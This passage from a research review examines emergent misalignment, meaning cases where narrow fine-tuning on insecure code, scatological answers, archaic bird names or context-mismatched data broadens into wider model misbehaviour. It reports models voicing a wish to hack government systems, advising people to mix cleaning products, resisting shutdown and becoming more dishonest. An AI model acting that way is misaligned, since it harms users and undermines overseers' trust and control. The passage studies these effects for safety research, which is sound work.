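Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as what it writes. A general loss of ability can't easily explain why the request made a difference, because the insecure code was the same with and without it. The shared-inference hypothesis explains this well, since a request removes the evidence of malice from insecure code, as it does from swearing.

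The effect of this training was nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. A more capable model may be better at working out what kind of person would behave in a certain way, even when this makes its own conduct worse.

The model trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them as Python strings or in JSON, a format for structured data. Another model was trained on number sequences produced by a model that had been told to be evil. It behaved worst when the questions resembled its training examples. Even without such training, a model's values can shift with the task, so its conduct seems to depend partly on the kind of text it is writing. The model may be inferring something about the situation, or it may just tend to repeat what it learned from similar text.

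The insecure code experiment shows that one breach of a norm can lead to others, but not that poor wording can lead to them, because insecure code is a fault of conduct rather than register. The profanity experiment is more relevant to register, but its effects were much milder and it is much weaker evidence.

### Correct answers in odd taste

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* comes closer to testing style. Its author fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 short answers that were correct but concerned excrement wherever possible. In one example, the user asks what someone might find on a pavement and the assistant answers "Dog poo". The author then asked the model each of the eight questions 200 times. Harmful answers were rare but more common than before the training. They weren't just about excrement, and included a wish to hack into government systems and advice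 to mix household cleaning products.

A co-author of the insecure-code research commented that fine-tuning can cause 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions even on benign data. The author then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the scatological model.

The control was imperfect because the model was initially less likely to produce the scatological answers than the ordinary ones. The average loss per token started at about 6 for the scatological answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, which means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 0.25% (e^−6) and 5% (e^−3), respectively. Both losses fell to about 1 during training, so the scatological training had to change the model more.

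A further trial suggests that surprise isn't the whole explanation. A commenter rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The mystical answers started with an even higher loss, about 7, but caused less misalignment. Perhaps the model associates toilet humour more strongly than mysticism with troublemakers. As another commenter suggested, people who answer "dog poo" may be more likely than most to misbehave elsewhere.

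This experiment was an afternoon's work on one small model, and it doesn't isolate register, because the scatological answers differed from the control answers in content as well as wording. For example, dog mess and a lamp post are both correct things to find on a pavement, but they are different things. The swearing experiment held content constant much more carefully.

### Old bird names

A style can suggest when a speaker lived as well as whether they are kind. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. The bird names alone apparently suggested a nineteenth-century speaker, and the model adopted that speaker's facts as well as the vocabulary.

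This supports the idea that models infer a speaker from wording, since a bird's name has no other connection to the number of US states. It provides no evidence about honesty or harm. A model that tells a schoolchild today that there are 38 states is misinforming the child, even though a Victorian who said the same thing would have been telling the truth as far as they knew.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for more cases of this sort. They found 6,575 sets of about 150 training examples each that seemed ordinary but changed a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it write as if it lived in the nineteenth century or resist being shut down. They searched with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the sets had the same side effect on all five other models they tried. For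 the nineteenth-century persona, the figure was 85%.

These results can't show how often ordinary training data has side effects, because the search selected data that had them. Many of the effects were also small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. But such effects have occurred outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made the model more dishonest.

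People were poor at predicting the side effects. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. A developer who fine-tunes a model on polite letters to patients, for example, therefore can't rule out an effect on its conduct by reading the letters, and should test for one.

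### Whether an inferred speaker is the cause

Researchers have looked for the supposed speaker inside models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a set of directions in a model's internal activity that represented personas before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added it to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, it caused misalignment, up to 45.4% at the largest amount added. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

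Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with being an assistant. Adjusting single features could make aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time or bring misaligned ones almost back to normal.

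They also found that training on bad documents written by people didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on requests and replies that a model had generated from those documents did. This is consistent with the model inferring what the speaker is like from the text, since the assistant is the speaker only in the chat replies. Other differences between the two kinds of text could also explain the result.

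*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the training data in an ordinary way, and that researchers can predict it from how the model represents text before fine-tuning. On this view, a model carries a habit over to questions that it represents similarly. The paper rejects the persona explanation, which it says makes the result sound more human than it is. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that the habit spreads so far because the general solution fits the data more efficiently and is more stable. A model can learn to misbehave on the training task alone, but only if training also penalizes changes to its other answers.

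These accounts are partly compatible, because a persona could be one of the things that similar representations share. For register, the persona account predicts that the spread depends on what kind of person a style suggests, while the similarity account predicts that it depends on how closely the new request resembles the training examples, whoever seems to be speaking. An experimenter could compare the two by training a model on profane answers about one topic, then testing it on distant topics where a person who swears would also behave badly.

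Surface features can mislead researchers too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

All of this evidence concerns training that makes conduct worse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that bad conduct could also affect register. Models fine-tuned on harmful data became worse at answering questionnaires in the role of different people. Their ratings were more extreme, and they varied more when the models answered the same question again in the same role. A model that can't keep its characters distinct would presumably also have trouble with registers, but the study measured ratings, not letters or conversations.

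Damage in either direction also supports the hypothesis less strongly than improvement would, because the same damage can impair two abilities even when improving one would not improve the other. To show that register training improves conduct, researchers would have to train one model to adapt its wording to many different readers and another on the same content in a single style, then check whether the first had become more honest or discreet than the second.

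### Right in one context, wrong in another

A model can also learn good conduct in one setting and apply it in another where it does harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call this context confusion in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs at a time. Every answer was acceptable in its own context, and they removed the few that a judge model considered misaligned.

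They used three pairs of training and test contexts. In the first, the training answers selected animals by sex, which is normal in breeding livestock, and the test questions were about treating men and women fairly, for instance at work. In the second, the training answers recommended keeping or sharing research data, and the test questions were about the private data of people who used an app. In the third, the training answers described dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs, as facts, and the test questions were about people's physical safety.

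Before training, the models gave misaligned answers on gender equality 0.6% to 3.4% of the time, depending on the model. After training, the range was 29.2% to 51.1%. On privacy, the range rose from 0.2%–2.4% to 11.9%–31.2%.

| Test | Before training | After livestock training | After research-data training | After dangerous-acts training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
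| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| The eight general questions | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Failures rose mainly on the test that matched the training. Privacy failures more than tripled after training on livestock or dangerous acts, but they rose much more after training on privacy. Physical safety failures fell after the two unrelated kinds of training.

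This counts against a single general faculty for following norms, because damage to such a faculty should have shown up in all three kinds of conduct. The models' internal activity also seemed to count against it. Bakman and colleagues found that the directions for their three kinds of failure were almost unrelated. In other research, models trained on different kinds of bad data had developed very similar directions for misalignment, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated).

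The result also complicates the shared-inference hypothesis. A responsible assistant would advise keeping research data, so that advice isn't evidence of a careless or malicious speaker, and the persona selection model correctly predicts no broad change in conduct. But it doesn't explain why the language model then gave bad advice about an app. The language model seems to have failed to tell the situations apart. Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the training and test questions similarly from the beginning, and that making those representations less alike during training reduced the confusion in most cases.

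A model's inference about the speaker may therefore affect its conduct broadly, while its inferences about the situation can be wrong in some settings and right in others. Register mismatches could arise from such local errors. A model trained on notes to consultants might start abbreviating in letters to patients because both discuss the same blood tests, yet still write good letters to landlords.

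These figures probably overstate what ordinary fine-tuning would do, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. When they reworded the privacy questions, the failure rates fell but stayed well above their starting level. The researchers also found a natural example in Dolly, a public set of training questions. Some of its questions ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on 391 of these made models more willing to choose between groups of people than training on 391 random questions did, for example when asked which job applicants to avoid.

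The remedies were specific to the kind of failure too. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the research-data training didn't reliably reduce privacy failures, but adding 50 good answers about privacy brought them back to their original level. Showing the model good examples in the prompt also worked well in nearly every case. Telling it to distinguish carefully between contexts helped a little with privacy and sometimes made the other failures worse. If register works the same way, training a model to write to patients won't make it much more discreet with employers, and a developer would need examples of each.

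### The missing comparison across models

The simplest way to test whether register competence goes with norm-following would be to score many models on both and calculate the correlation. None of the studies described so far reports this correlation. The data would be fairly easy to collect, but interpreting them would take some care.

A raw correlation would mean little, because general capability could produce it. Suppose register scores and conduct scores had a correlation of .6 across models, and each had a correlation of .7 with capability. The partial correlation, which estimates how closely register and conduct go together among equally capable models, is

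(r(register, conduct) − r(register, capability) × r(conduct, capability)) / √((1 − r(register, capability)²) × (1 − r(conduct, capability)²))

With these figures, the partial correlation is (.60 − .49)/(1 − .49), or about .22. Most of the apparently strong relationship would be due to capability.

Even the partial correlation of .22 could result from noise in the capability score. If a fifth of the variation in that score were measurement error, the true correlation of capability with each of the other two scores would be .7/√.8, or about .78. The partial correlation would then be (.60 − .61)/(1 − .61), which is slightly below zero. Researchers should therefore average several capability tests and estimate how reliable the average is.

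The number of models matters just as much. With 20 models, an observed correlation of .4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.05 to .72, so it is compatible with no relationship and with a very strong one. A partial correlation of .22 would have an interval from about −.26 to .61, and excluding zero would take about 85 models. Models from one family also share training data and methods, so 85 models from six companies would provide much less information than 85 independent ones. Including base models would make the correlation even harder to interpret, since they tend to write more like people but haven't been trained in how an assistant should behave.

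The answer could depend on which conduct score a study uses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave badly in different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. Register competence might go with discretion about private information, which depends heavily on the reader, but be unrelated to willingness to help make a weapon. Studies should therefore report honesty, privacy and harm separately.

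A study of this question should also keep style out of the conduct scores. The profanity experiment showed that a judge may mark down a model's conduct because of its wording. If the same judge also scored register, this bias would affect both scores and create a correlation between them. Restating every reply in the same neutral style before scoring its conduct would remove most of this problem, and different judges should score register and conduct.

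Testing one model on many requests would avoid the problem of having too few models to compare. A researcher could write 500 requests like the one for an email to the manager, each including a private detail that the email should leave out. Suppose the model got the tone wrong in 100 of the emails and revealed the detail in 50. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, about 10 emails would contain both (500 × 0.2 × 0.1). If 30 did, the mistakes would tend to occur together, though perhaps only because some requests were harder than others.

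To rule that out, the researcher could then add to each request a sentence that identifies the reader without mentioning tone or privacy, such as "She's my line manager and we've only met twice". The shared-inference hypothesis predicts that this sentence would reduce both kinds of mistake, mostly in the same emails. If it corrected the tone but the model still revealed the diagnosis, the model would have identified the reader but failed to apply its knowledge about privacy, as the separate-skills hypothesis predicts.
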